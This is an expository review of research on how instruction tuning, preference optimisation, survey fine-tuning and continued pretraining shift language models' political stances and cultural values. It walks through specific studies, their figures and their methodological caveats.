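drift time = (updates until v(T, s) comes close to its highest or lowest value) / (all updates)

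Here v(T, s) is the average probability that the model's answers on topic T take stance s, which can be support, neutral or oppose. "Close" means within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the extreme value.

When Llama 3B trained on WildChat, the drift magnitude for neutral answers on immigration was 0.38, and the drift time was 0.09. In other words, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points and had nearly peaked after 9 per cent of the training. The training made three passes over the data, which gives the number of examples:

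- 255,751 examples × 3 passes = 767,253 exposures
- 767,253 × 0.09 ≈ 69,000 exposures

This is little more than a quarter of the first pass, so the model had seen about 69,000 different examples, most of which presumably had nothing to do with immigration. The figure is best treated as an upper limit, because the researchers saved the model only every 500 updates of 128 examples each and so had no measurements between the start and 64,000 examples. The stance could have settled after 500 or 5,000 examples and produced the same results.

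Which way the stance moved depended on the dataset. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by only 0.01, while support rose by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues traced the difference to the datasets. Among the examples closest in subject to the test questions, 72.3 per cent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined, 62 per cent were refusals and 38 per cent were balanced discussions.

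Much of this new "neutrality" was therefore GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to answer, passed on through its transcripts. Alpaca's supportive slant may similarly come from synthetic instruction data, which tends to be agreeable. A model that agrees with whatever a question proposes would score as supporting both immigration and the death penalty. A national builder who translates a foreign chatbot's answers into the local language could import both tendencies even if the data contains no political examples.

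### Why ordinary preference data changed little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the instruction-tuned models on two standard preference datasets of 60,908 pairs each, using three algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, so the language model could pick up any bias the reward model has inherited. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from the pairs, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. SimPO doesn't use the frozen copy, and its updates shrink once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

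Most stances stayed close to where instruction tuning had left them. On abortion, training on the UltraFeedback dataset moved no stance's probability by more than 0.13 under any algorithm. But one algorithm, SimPO, raised support for climate action by 0.27, so the researchers' description of the drift as minimal does not hold for every topic.

They attribute this to a low "value gap", meaning that the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test this explanation, they had another model, Qwen2.5 72B, write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, an average of about 860 per topic. They then ran the training twice, once with the supporting answers preferred and once with the opposing ones.

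DPO with these pairs substantially shifted the values of the WildChat-trained Llama 3B. Support for abortion rose by 0.84 when the supporting answers were preferred, and opposition rose by 0.90 when the labels were reversed. On immigration, the corresponding figures were 0.53 and 0.46. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. Evidently, preference optimisation can change values, and ordinary preference data did little because of what it contained.

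The ranking of the algorithms is less certain. DPO ran at a learning rate of 0.00001, 20 times the rate used for the other two, which could partly explain its larger effect. PPO did have an effect in models that had started from Alpaca, where it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 when the preferred answers opposed it. But the paper gives identical magnitudes for Llama and Qwen in that condition, so one set is presumably a copying error.

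### When the data disagree

Local data usually contain conflicting opinions. To test what a model learns from such a mix, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the share of opinions from each side. They used American survey questions on which two groups gave different majority answers. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

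The researchers trained on half of the questions, each in 25 rewordings, and held out the other half. The 2,500 training examples for party came from only 100 different questions, the 1,950 for education from 78, and the 1,300 for religion from 52. For each pair of groups, the researchers built eleven versions of the corpus, varying the share of examples with the first group's answer, p, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

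They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B along five paths, all starting with instruction tuning:

- instruction tuning alone
- instruction tuning, then DPO
- instruction tuning, then GRPO
- instruction tuning, then DPO, then GRPO
- instruction tuning, then GRPO, then DPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. Here the model answered each prompt eight times, and training favoured the answers that matched a target drawn from one group or the other. In the main experiment, each path used an even split until its last stage, which used the unbalanced corpus.

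The agreement score counts the questions on which the model's answer matches each group's majority answer, n₁ and n₂:

A(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with the two groups equally often. The amplification score measures how far the model goes beyond the imbalance in its data:

amplification = A(p) − p when p > 0.5, and p − A(p) when p < 0.5

After instruction tuning on a corpus in which 60 per cent of the answers were Democratic, for example, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72, so its amplification was 0.12. When 80 per cent of the answers came from college graduates, the agreement score was 0.97.

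On questions that training had covered, average amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training path. For Llama with groups defined by party, it averaged 14 percentage points after instruction tuning alone, 18 after instruction tuning and then DPO, and almost nothing after GRPO was added as a third stage. Amplification largely disappeared when the models learned to reason before answering, and agreement then rose roughly in line with the share in the data.

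Part of the amplification arises because the score records only the model's most probable answer. If a model copies its corpus perfectly by giving the Democratic answer with a probability of 60 per cent on every question, its agreement score is 1, because its most probable answer is always Democratic. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank, most of all after instruction tuning alone, but it remained positive on average. If a deployed model always gives its most probable answer, a modest majority of local opinions in the data could still look like near-unanimity to users.

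### Questions that training did not cover

On questions left out of training, the models moved in the same direction but less far. Agreement changed with the share of one-sided data mainly between 30 and 70 per cent and levelled off outside that range, so raising the share from 70 to 100 per cent added little. On average, 43 of the 45 combinations showed no amplification.

How much the training carried over to questions it hadn't covered depended on the groups. For Llama, the average distance from equal agreement on party questions was 36 points where training had covered them and 19 where it hadn't. For education, the distances were 37 and 9 points. This is likely because party positions tend to go together. Someone who knows a person's view on gun control can often guess their view on taxes, but a university degree is a weaker clue. National values may behave more like party positions or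 more like views linked to education, depending on how much the base model's training data covered the country.

Persona selection would predict this levelling off. Once the data have made it clear who is speaking, more answers from the same speaker add little information about questions they don't address. To shift the model's answers to those questions further, a builder would probably need examples that cover them, rather than a purer version of the same set.

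This experiment has a serious problem, though. The models answered with an option number, so each training target was little more than a digit. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options but not the numbers, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too. The models had partly learned to choose high or low numbers. Because survey options run from one end of a scale to the other, this tendency could carry over to new questions and look like a general change of opinion. On 67 per cent of the religion questions used in training, for instance, the evangelical answer had the higher number. The results on questions the training data didn't cover therefore probably overstate how far the opinions themselves spread.

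Another experiment in the same study suggests that the models had learned more than a preference for certain numbers. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite preferences each answer 5,000 questions on commonsense reasoning, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on these answers alone. The smaller models differed on the opinion questions in the same direction as their teachers, even when trained on the mathematics answers, which the teachers wrote out in full. The effect was small, with average gaps of 1.5 to 5.6 points on covered questions, compared with 63 points between the teachers. Still, exercises written by a foreign model may not be neutral.

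### Mixing opinions with general tasks

Builders usually mix opinion-bearing examples with a much larger set of general instructions. Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan answers with either 10,000 examples from Alpaca or all 52,000. The partisan answers shifted Llama's stances substantially even in the larger mixture, where they made up about 2 per cent of the examples. Liu and colleagues mixed 2,500 opinions on party with up to 12,500 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. An equal amount of general data reduced amplification slightly, and adding more made no consistent difference.

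In both cases, the number of opinion examples stayed the same while their share fell, and the effect mostly survived. This suggests that the number of relevant examples matters more than their share of the mix, at least when the other data don't contradict them. Neither test made that share as small as it could be in some national models. If a builder added 5,000 local answers to the 626,000 purely English pairs in the EstLLM instruction data, the local answers would make up 0.8 per cent of the combined data. The English pairs would also contain stances of their own, as WildChat did.

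### What a further round of training removes

Liu and colleagues tested how easily further training can remove a learned preference. They first trained eleven copies of Llama on different mixtures of party opinions, which produced agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy again on every mixture and tested it on the questions that training had covered.

A second round of instruction tuning removed every preference, however strong. All eleven copies reached equal agreement when the new mixture was between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic. This counts against the simplest version of Bayesian updating, in which evenly divided evidence should leave the earlier odds unchanged. Here, the most recent data largely replaced the effect of the earlier data. However, the new data only changed the answers to the same questions, which is easier than replacing a character.

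Models trained with DPO kept much more of the old preference. An evenly split set of pairs left each copy close to where it had started, and the most extreme copies needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to reach equal agreement. On the path with DPO then GRPO, four of the eleven Llama copies, five of the Qwen copies and eight of the OLMo copies did not reach equal agreement under any final mixture. In these longer paths, the middle stage had repeated the original mixture, so the models had learned the old preference twice.

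Learning rates complicate this comparison too. Instruction tuning used a learning rate of 0.0002, 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO. The EstLLM builders used the same ratio between instruction tuning and preference optimisation, so a national builder could well see the same pattern, but the learning rates may be as much a cause of it as the algorithms.

### The same answers with a different history

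Two models can give the same answers and still differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues tested this on 297 versions of Llama with different training histories. They pushed each version towards the group it agreed with less and measured the flip rate, which is the share of answers that had matched the group it agreed with more and then switched to the other group's answer.

The pushes included a prompt that ordered the model to give the opposing answer, the removal of half the last stage's parameter changes, and further training on 40 opposing examples about other questions. These are the average flip rates on covered questions:

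| Preference after first stage → after last stage | Prompt ordering the opposing answer (two stages) | Half of last update removed (two stages) | 40 opposing examples (two stages) | 40 opposing examples (three stages) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral → Democratic | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Neutral → Republican | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Democratic → Democratic | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
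| Republican → Republican | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Republican → Democratic | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Democratic → Republican | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

An audit that only prompts a model can miss how easily further training would change its answers. Models that had switched from Republican to Democratic looked very stable under prompting, with a flip rate of only 0.02. But after three stages of training, fine-tuning on 40 opposing examples flipped 83 per cent of their Democratic answers, compared with 28 per cent for models that had been Democratic throughout.

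Removing half of the last update also separated the groups sharply, but this was partly to be expected, because if the last stage caused the reversal, undoing half of it is bound to push the model back. The test with 40 examples is more informative because all the models received the same kind of new training. The averages for models that switched from Republican to Democratic come from only eight versions after two stages and twelve after three. However, Qwen and OLMo showed the same overall pattern under both changes to the parameters.

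Reversing the models' preference didn't amount to rewriting their values, because the old preference was so easy to restore. That old preference came from an earlier round of instruction tuning on 2,500 opinions, not from pretraining. The researchers couldn't measure the base models' own preferences, because before any fine-tuning those models chose the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of the questions in every set. The experiments therefore don't show how firmly values from trillions of tokens of pretraining would hold.

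### Values at each stage of Olmo 3

Controlled experiments use small, artificial datasets, but Olmo 3 makes it possible to check the pattern in a developer's complete training pipeline. Researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model after each stage on 43,960 user requests, each involving an implicit choice between two values from a list of 265. A judge model scored every answer on both values, and the researchers used the scores to rank all 265 values at each stage.

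The ranking changed most during ordinary instruction tuning and DPO. It changed less during an earlier round of supervised training on worked reasoning, and least during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Preference optimisation therefore had a considerable effect in this pipeline, unlike in most of Bhatia and colleagues' tests with standard preference data. The two results are consistent if the responses in Olmo's preference pairs differed in something the test measures, and the direction of the changes suggests what that difference was.

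Instruction tuning, which included explicit safety data, raised cautious values such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma. DPO then lowered them and raised values such as luxury and sexual freedom. Much of this movement reflects changes in how readily the model refuses requests. Refusals score highest on many of the cautious values, so a model that refuses more often scores higher on all of those at once. We can therefore learn very little from such a shift about the model's values on religion or the duties of grown children.

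The researchers also continued training the instruction-tuned Olmo on WildChat, once on the whole set and once on only the half that leaned towards the cautious values. Training on that half made the model more cautious than training on the whole set did.

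## Experiments that fine-tune on national surveys and cultural data

National surveys seem ideal for training a model on a country's values, because their questions are directly about values and their samples represent the population. Several groups have fine-tuned models on thousands of survey answers. Most trained the model to answer as a certain kind of person from a named country, but didn't test how it answers when the prompt doesn't specify such a person.

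### From survey answers to training examples

A survey has at most a few hundred questions, so researchers reword them to create more training examples. *CultureLLM* (2024) pairs World Values Survey questions with one culture's answers, then automatically generates many rewordings of each question and keeps the answer the same. It fine-tunes a separate model for each culture.

Later experiments often train one model on data from many countries and describe the respondent in the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain a description of a 45-year-old married woman from Morocco and a question about how much she trusts people of another religion. The model is trained to predict the number she gave the interviewer.

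Fine-tuning on survey answers labeled by country teaches the model p(answer | question, country), whereas a value default is p(answer | question). A model could learn to imitate Moroccans perfectly and still give its old advice to a user who mentions no country.

### Fourteen countries and nearly one answer

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six chat models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on 24,324 survey examples from 14 countries. They used 20 respondents per country and 31 questions in three wordings each, for at most 1,860 examples per country. Every prompt named the country and the respondent's region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. The test used other respondents but the same 31 topics, so it shows whether a model can predict new people's answers but not whether it can extend a country's outlook to new topics.

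The alignment score gives partial credit on ordered scales, so an answer one step away on a four-point scale gets two-thirds credit. Fine-tuning on data from all 14 countries raised the score, which is out of 100, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 2) and 11.9 points (Mistral).

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers differed between people from different countries. Human respondents scored 37.9 on this measure of diversity. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards. The average number of different options the models used per question fell from two or three to between 1.1 and 1.7, compared with 3.6 for people. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of the human respondents chose "trust somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" for every respondent.

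The models always gave their most probable answer, which exaggerates how uniform their answers are, as it did in the experiments with opinion mixtures. But the versions that had not been fine-tuned also gave their most probable answer, and their answers varied much more.

Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of models on 20,643 examples that excluded the United States and Australia. Alignment across all 14 countries still rose, and diversity stayed low. They didn't score the two omitted countries separately, so it is unclear whether the models got better or worse at imitating Americans and Australians. Gemma's diversity fell the lowest, to 0.5, which means it gave almost the same answers for every country. Any improvement it made on the omitted countries would have come from better all-purpose answers, not from knowledge of those countries.

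Alignment can also fall for some groups while the average rises. For the Nigerian group that the models matched worst, Qwen 2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after training on all 14 countries. Three of the six models improved on that group after the same training, although Zhang and colleagues describe the damage as common to every model family. All six got worse only when the training data left out the United States and Australia.

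### How accuracy can rise while disagreement disappears

Suppose 60 per cent of people in country A think divorce can be justified and 40 per cent don't, while country B splits 55 to 45. One model has learned these proportions but can't predict who holds which view, so it answers at random in those proportions. In country A, its answer matches a given person's with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Another model answers "yes" for everybody.

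| Model | Accuracy in country A | Accuracy in country B | Share answering "no" in A and B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random answers in the right proportions | 52% | 50.5% | 40% and 45% |
| Always "yes" | 60% | 55% | 0% and 0% |

The second model is more accurate in both countries. It has also erased the minority in each and the difference between them.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports a similar result. Ziaei trained models on up to 100,000 pairs of respondents and questions from 12 countries, then tested them on six survey questions that were not among the 15 used in training. This was a harder test of generalisation than the one with 14 countries. Each prompt contained a profile of about 60 words that named the country and summarised the respondent's values. The summary drew partly on answers to two of the six test questions, but leaving those two out didn't change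 the overall pattern.

The accuracy of Tulu 3 70B, an openly documented chat model built on Llama 3.1, rose by 8.2 points to 57.9 per cent. Qwen 3.5 9B gained 14.5 points from supervised training and 14.6 from DPO, reaching about 53 per cent. Those gains look less impressive beside two simple rules: always giving the most common answer to each question scores 52.6 per cent, and always giving the most common answer in each country scores 63.2. Qwen therefore only matched the first rule, which ignores both the respondent and the country, and Tulu ended up halfway between the two.

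To measure disagreement, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of the human answers for each question in each country. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as people's. Training on survey data with DPO lowered the ratio from 0.64 to 0.50 for Tulu and from 0.73 to 0.62 for Qwen.

Most of the narrowing had happened earlier, though. Tulu's developers published its intermediate versions, so Ziaei could follow the same model from its base through general post-training:

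| Stage | Accuracy | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After general instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After general preference optimisation | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After further training on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Across all countries, general instruction tuning cut the ratio from 1.22 to 0.59 and raised accuracy by less than a point. The base model's answers varied more than people's, so some of that variation must have been noise. The base model also needed a different prompt format. Still, its answer distributions were closer to the human ones than those of any other model in the study. A national builder who starts from a foreign chat model probably inherits this narrowing before adding any local data.

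Some loss of spread in the answers is unavoidable, because a 60-word profile doesn't determine what a person thinks. Ziaei estimated that an ideal model giving the average answer for each profile would have a spread ratio of about 0.31. The survey-trained Tulu stayed well above that in the Western countries but fell to 0.11 in Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, so its answers there didn't reflect differences that the profiles did contain.

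Sampling with more randomness hardly helped. At a temperature of 1, which uses the model's probabilities unaltered, only 3.7 per cent of Tulu's answers changed and its ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. A different prompt worked better on GPT-4o. By default, GPT-4o answered "never justifiable" for every respondent when asked about a man beating his wife. When Ziaei prompted it for a probability distribution over the answers and sampled from that, the spread of answers to this question matched the human spread, although accuracy across all six questions fell by 12 points. GPT-4o evidently had some information about the disagreement that didn't appear in its ordinary answers. Ziaei didn't try this prompt on the survey-trained models.

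### When training on one country moves the others

Much smaller amounts of data can also have broad effects. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) fine-tuned Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. They identified the five demographic groups whose answers it reproduced worst, all of them American, and built 1,180 training pairs from each group's most common answer to each of 236 survey questions unrelated to religion. They tested the model on a single question, which asked how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. Every training and test prompt named a country, sex, age group and level of education.

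The researchers measured the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one, counting both how much probability would have to move and how far along the scale. The distance fell for all five American groups, by 16.8 per cent on average. It rose for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, with an average increase of 50.2 per cent across all 23. For Slovaks, whom the researchers used as a stand-in for Poles, the distance fell by 10.4 per cent.

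The survey averages of 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China explain the pattern, because a general shift towards higher numbers improves the match with the first two countries and worsens it with China. After training, the five groups that Bielik matched worst were all older Chinese people.

The same procedure failed with Qwen3 4B, which was trained on 1,003 answers from five Chinese groups. Its ratings of God's importance rose, although a more secular outlook should have lowered them, and its answers for four of the five groups moved further from the survey. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model was too small or that its earlier alignment training made its values harder to change.

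Both models may instead have learned to choose higher numbers, as the models trained on opinion mixtures partly did. The training targets were bare numbers, and both models gave higher numbers after fine-tuning, whether the data came from religious Americans or secular Chinese. A single test question can't rule out this explanation.

Either way, naming the country in the prompt didn't confine the effect to that country. This is some evidence against the prediction, drawn from persona selection, that most of the change should be tied to the country named. The test isn't decisive, because each training set covered only one country and so didn't train the model to treat countries differently. The researchers also didn't ask the question without a persona, so the effect on the default is unknown.

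Training a separate model for each culture doesn't guarantee that each model will be specific to its culture. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) made ten adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, each a small set of extra parameters trained for six passes over one culture's survey data. They tested every adapter on a very different task, judging whether texts from each of the ten cultures were offensive. The basic prompt for this task named the country. If the adapters had learned national values, the Korean one should have done best on Korean texts, and likewise for the others, but no such pattern appeared.

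The base model's average score rose from 23.8 to 27.2, while the chat version's fell from 30.0 to 28.0. Both gave fewer invalid answers after training, so Adilazuarda and colleagues concluded that the survey data had mainly taught the models to follow instructions. Adding descriptions of social situations from NormAd, a collection of norms from many countries, considerably improved the chat version's scores and raised a measure of cultural distinctiveness from 0.76 to 0.89. That measure divides the score of a culture's own adapter by the best score any adapter achieves on that culture, so ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1. The adapters' lack of an advantage on their own cultures is better evidence about distinctiveness than this measure.

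### Changing ratings without naming a country

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to testing the default, because its prompts named no country or persona. The researchers wrote 594 statements expressing the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, achievement and conformity. They had three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly each statement motivated their actions. Rewording the prompts gave about 16,000 examples. To weaken one value, the researchers set all its ratings to 1 and kept the model's original ratings for the other values.

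Most of the 16,000 examples therefore taught the model to stay as it was. Conformity, for instance, accounted for 55 of the 594 statements, or roughly 1,500 examples. A control model was trained on the same prompts with no ratings changed. Most cultural fine-tuning studies lack such a control.

On new statements about the weakened value, ratings fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings for the other values moved by only 0.2 to 0.6. These test questions closely resembled the training questions. The researchers also tried 2,838 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labelled the main value at stake in each post and the verdict that someone who cared little about it would favour. The score was

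gain = Σ wᵢ (pᵢ after training − pᵢ in the control)

where pᵢ is the probability of each of three verdicts. The weight wᵢ is 1 for the verdict expected from someone who cares little about the value, −1 for the verdict expected from someone who cares a lot, and 0.5 for the remaining one.

Average gains were 5.1 per cent for Falcon 3, 10.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 per cent for Qwen3. Moving all the probability from one extreme verdict to the other would be a gain of 200 per cent, so even Qwen3's result is equivalent to moving about 9 percentage points of probability between the extremes. A drop of half the rating scale on the questionnaire corresponded to a modest change in judgement.

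For conformity, the ratings fell as intended, but the verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Nie and colleagues noticed that 74.5 per cent of the conformity statements contained words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" or "respect". When they rewrote the statements as active goals, the effect became positive in every model. Rewriting statements about self-direction, benevolence and universalism in terms of restraint weakened their effects. People often describe family duty as obedience or respect, so data on it could change a model's questionnaire answers but leave its advice to a grown child much the same.

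Strengthening a value by setting its ratings to 6 also had a weaker effect than lowering them to 1. Strengthening produced average gains in the intended direction of only 0.6 to 3.6 per cent, because most ratings started high and had less room to rise. None of these experiments tried to install a whole national profile, which would mean raising some values and lowering others at once.

### How much culture ordinary training data contains

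Builders who can't collect survey data may find little cultural material in existing instruction sets. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million texts and prompts by their cultural content. Such content appeared in 65 per cent of a sample of multilingual web text used for pretraining, but in only 12.1 per cent of Olmo 3's instruction data and 0.8 per cent of a set of reasoning exercises. The share was 17.9 per cent in the UltraFeedback preference data, so it doesn't fall at every stage of training.

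These figures are rough. The labels cover food, holidays and requests for translation as well as values, and even human annotators often disagreed about what counted as cultural. The comparison is also between whole web pages and prompts without their answers. Still, about 42 per cent of the instruction prompts that Sahu and colleagues labelled were mathematics, which has little cultural content.

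They then tested whether a builder could train on only the cultural part of a dataset. They translated 50,000 English prompts from the Olmo set into 66 languages, giving 3.1 million examples, and kept the 474,800 with a cultural label. They further trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual chat model with 3.35 billion parameters, on these examples. Its accuracy on NormAd, which tests judgements about social norms in different countries, rose from 70.8 to 71.0 per cent, and its mathematics score fell by 5 points.

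This training set had about 20 times as many examples as the one in *Aligned but Flattened*, but it had almost no effect. The examples were probably translations of only about 7,500 different prompts (15 per cent of 50,000). All of them were originally in English, and none were written to teach a country's norms. The training data also didn't resemble the test questions, as it did in the survey experiments.

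Labelling the training examples worked better than selecting among them. Sahu and colleagues trained the base version of Tiny Aya on all 3.1 million examples, with tags for culture, region, subject, task and language. Compared with the same training without tags, accuracy rose by 8 points on NormAd and 6 on BBQ, a test of social bias, but fell by 1 point on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge. The instructions for the labelling model included examples from NormAd and BBQ but not from BLEnD, which may have favoured the two tests that improved. A region tag helps a model recognise which context it is in, which is different from changing what it assumes when there is no context. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much cultural data is needed for alignment.

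### The language of the data and its content

Local data usually differ from the original training data in both language and content, so it is hard to tell which one changed a model's values. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, separated the two by using parallel texts, which have the same content in several languages. They trained mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, tiny by current standards, on sentences from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They also used English articles from three news outlets with different politics. They tested the model on 237 survey questions rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences in 13 languages. The prompts named no country and didn't resemble the training text.

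Choenni and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 2,000 sentences of news or Wikipedia changed between 7 and 35 per cent of the answers, depending on the test language. Scripture changed slightly more, between 9 and 43 per cent. Of the three news sources, Reuters, the politically neutral one, tended to change the most answers. On average, only 14 per cent of the changes were unique to one training language. Using 10,000 sentences instead of 2,000 usually changed more answers, but sometimes fewer. They concluded that the amount of data mattered more than its language or source, although both could affect the direction of the change.

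If fine-tuning a small model on neutral news changes nearly as many answers as fine-tuning it on scripture, many of the changes probably reflect general disruption to the model rather than new values. Without a control trained on unrelated text, researchers could easily mistake this disruption for a cultural effect.

The content of the data can matter more than its language when the data express norms directly. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Jinnai that used preference optimisation to teach a model Japanese commonsense morality. English-language data reflecting Japanese norms worked better than Japanese-language data reflecting Western norms. Translating a foreign instruction set into the local language is therefore unlikely to supply local values, however many examples it produces.

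## Experiments that continue pretraining on raw text

In experiments, continued pretraining changed a model's values when the text favored one side or described how AI systems behave. Whether the change lasted through instruction tuning depended more on the content of the instruction-tuning data than on the amount of text used in continued pretraining.

### How much of a raw corpus takes sides

Most documents in a national corpus, such as match reports, recipes and product pages, take no stance on values. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political share of six English training sets. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each, excluding code and mathematics sections, and had two language models label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4 per cent of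 the pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with 2.46 per cent of the post-training documents. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the labelling models missed many left-leaning articles in a test on news.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also partly cancel out, so the difference between them matters as well as the total:

| Training set | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Difference |
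|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The Pile (pretraining of Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.71 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining of Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 1.75 |
| Dolma 3 (pretraining of Olmo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.67 |
| Dolmino 3 (midtraining of Olmo 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.21 |
| Olmo 3 instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 1.91 |
| Olmo 3 preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 1.46 |

Olmo 3's instruction data has less than half as much political material as its pretraining data, but its net left lean per document is slightly greater because so little of it leans right.

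A small share of a large corpus can still be a lot of text. If the 8.6 billion Estonian tokens in the EstLLM mixture resembled Dolma 3, and political documents were of average length, the gap between the amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text would be about 140 million tokens. That is nearly a hundred times the size of a 5,000-answer instruction set. This comparison overstates the influence of the raw text, though, because most of a partisan article may be names, dates and events. Politics is also only part of what values surveys cover.

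Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the data with those of the finished models on eight policy issues, using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of a model and a dataset it was trained on. For Olmo 3, it was already 0.91 or 0.92 in the base version and rose to 0.96 after instruction tuning. But the four pretraining sets correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model trained on any of them would probably have matched the others nearly as well. The results are consistent with models getting their political leanings from ordinary web text, but only experiments that change the text can show that they do.

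### Partisan corpora and small models

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment of this kind. The researchers continued the pretraining of GPT-2 and of RoBERTa, an older type of model that learns by filling in missing words. Both are tiny by current standards. They used six English corpora: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and posts from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning Reddit communities. Each Reddit corpus held an estimated 33 to 47 million tokens, based on the number and average length of its posts, and training could make up to 20 passes over it.

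The researchers placed each model on the political compass, which has a social and an economic axis, each running from −10 to 10. The largest shift they highlight came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller:

| Average change in RoBERTa's score | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---:|---:|
| After training on Reddit posts | 1.60 | 0.61 |
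| After training on news | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Reddit posts moved the social score more, and news moved the economic score more. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because news often reports on the economy, while political discussion on social media tends to concern social controversies.

They then varied the size of the corpus and the number of passes for RoBERTa to see whether more training would make the model extremely partisan. The economic scores stayed near the centre, and the social scores moved somewhat but never came close to either end of the scale. By contrast, Chen and colleagues moved GPT-3.5 by nearly the full range of their measure on some topics with 1,000 one-sided answers, or at most 100,000 words. The models and scoring methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if partisan text expresses little of its stance per word and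 includes a good deal of quotation and argument from the other side.

Another weakness is that the scores could have moved merely because training made agreement more likely in general. RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

Some of the difference remained after fine-tuning on another task. When the researchers trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, the left-leaning versions tended to do better on abuse aimed at minorities and the right-leaning ones on abuse aimed at white people and men. The gaps were mostly a point or two. Every version was fine-tuned on the same labelled data, so the partisan pretraining text must account for at least part of the gaps, unless they were chance variation between runs.

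### State media and a larger model

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on a much larger model, using heavily one-sided text. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on media that the Chinese state scripts or controls, then asked it about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons.

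That is about as many texts as an ordinary instruction set contains. So next-word training can change a model's stance without billions of tokens if nearly all the text expresses the same stance. The effect also spread to prompts in other languages, most strongly in languages with similar writing systems.

The 80 per cent figure records which of two answers was more favourable, not by how much, so a small shift that appeared in most answers would give the same number as a large one. The experiment also suggests that the effect survives instruction tuning. According to the project's companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, the model used for comparison had received instruction tuning but no additional pretraining, and the other models presumably went through the same tuning after their extra pretraining. The researchers also trained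 a version on general web text as a control.

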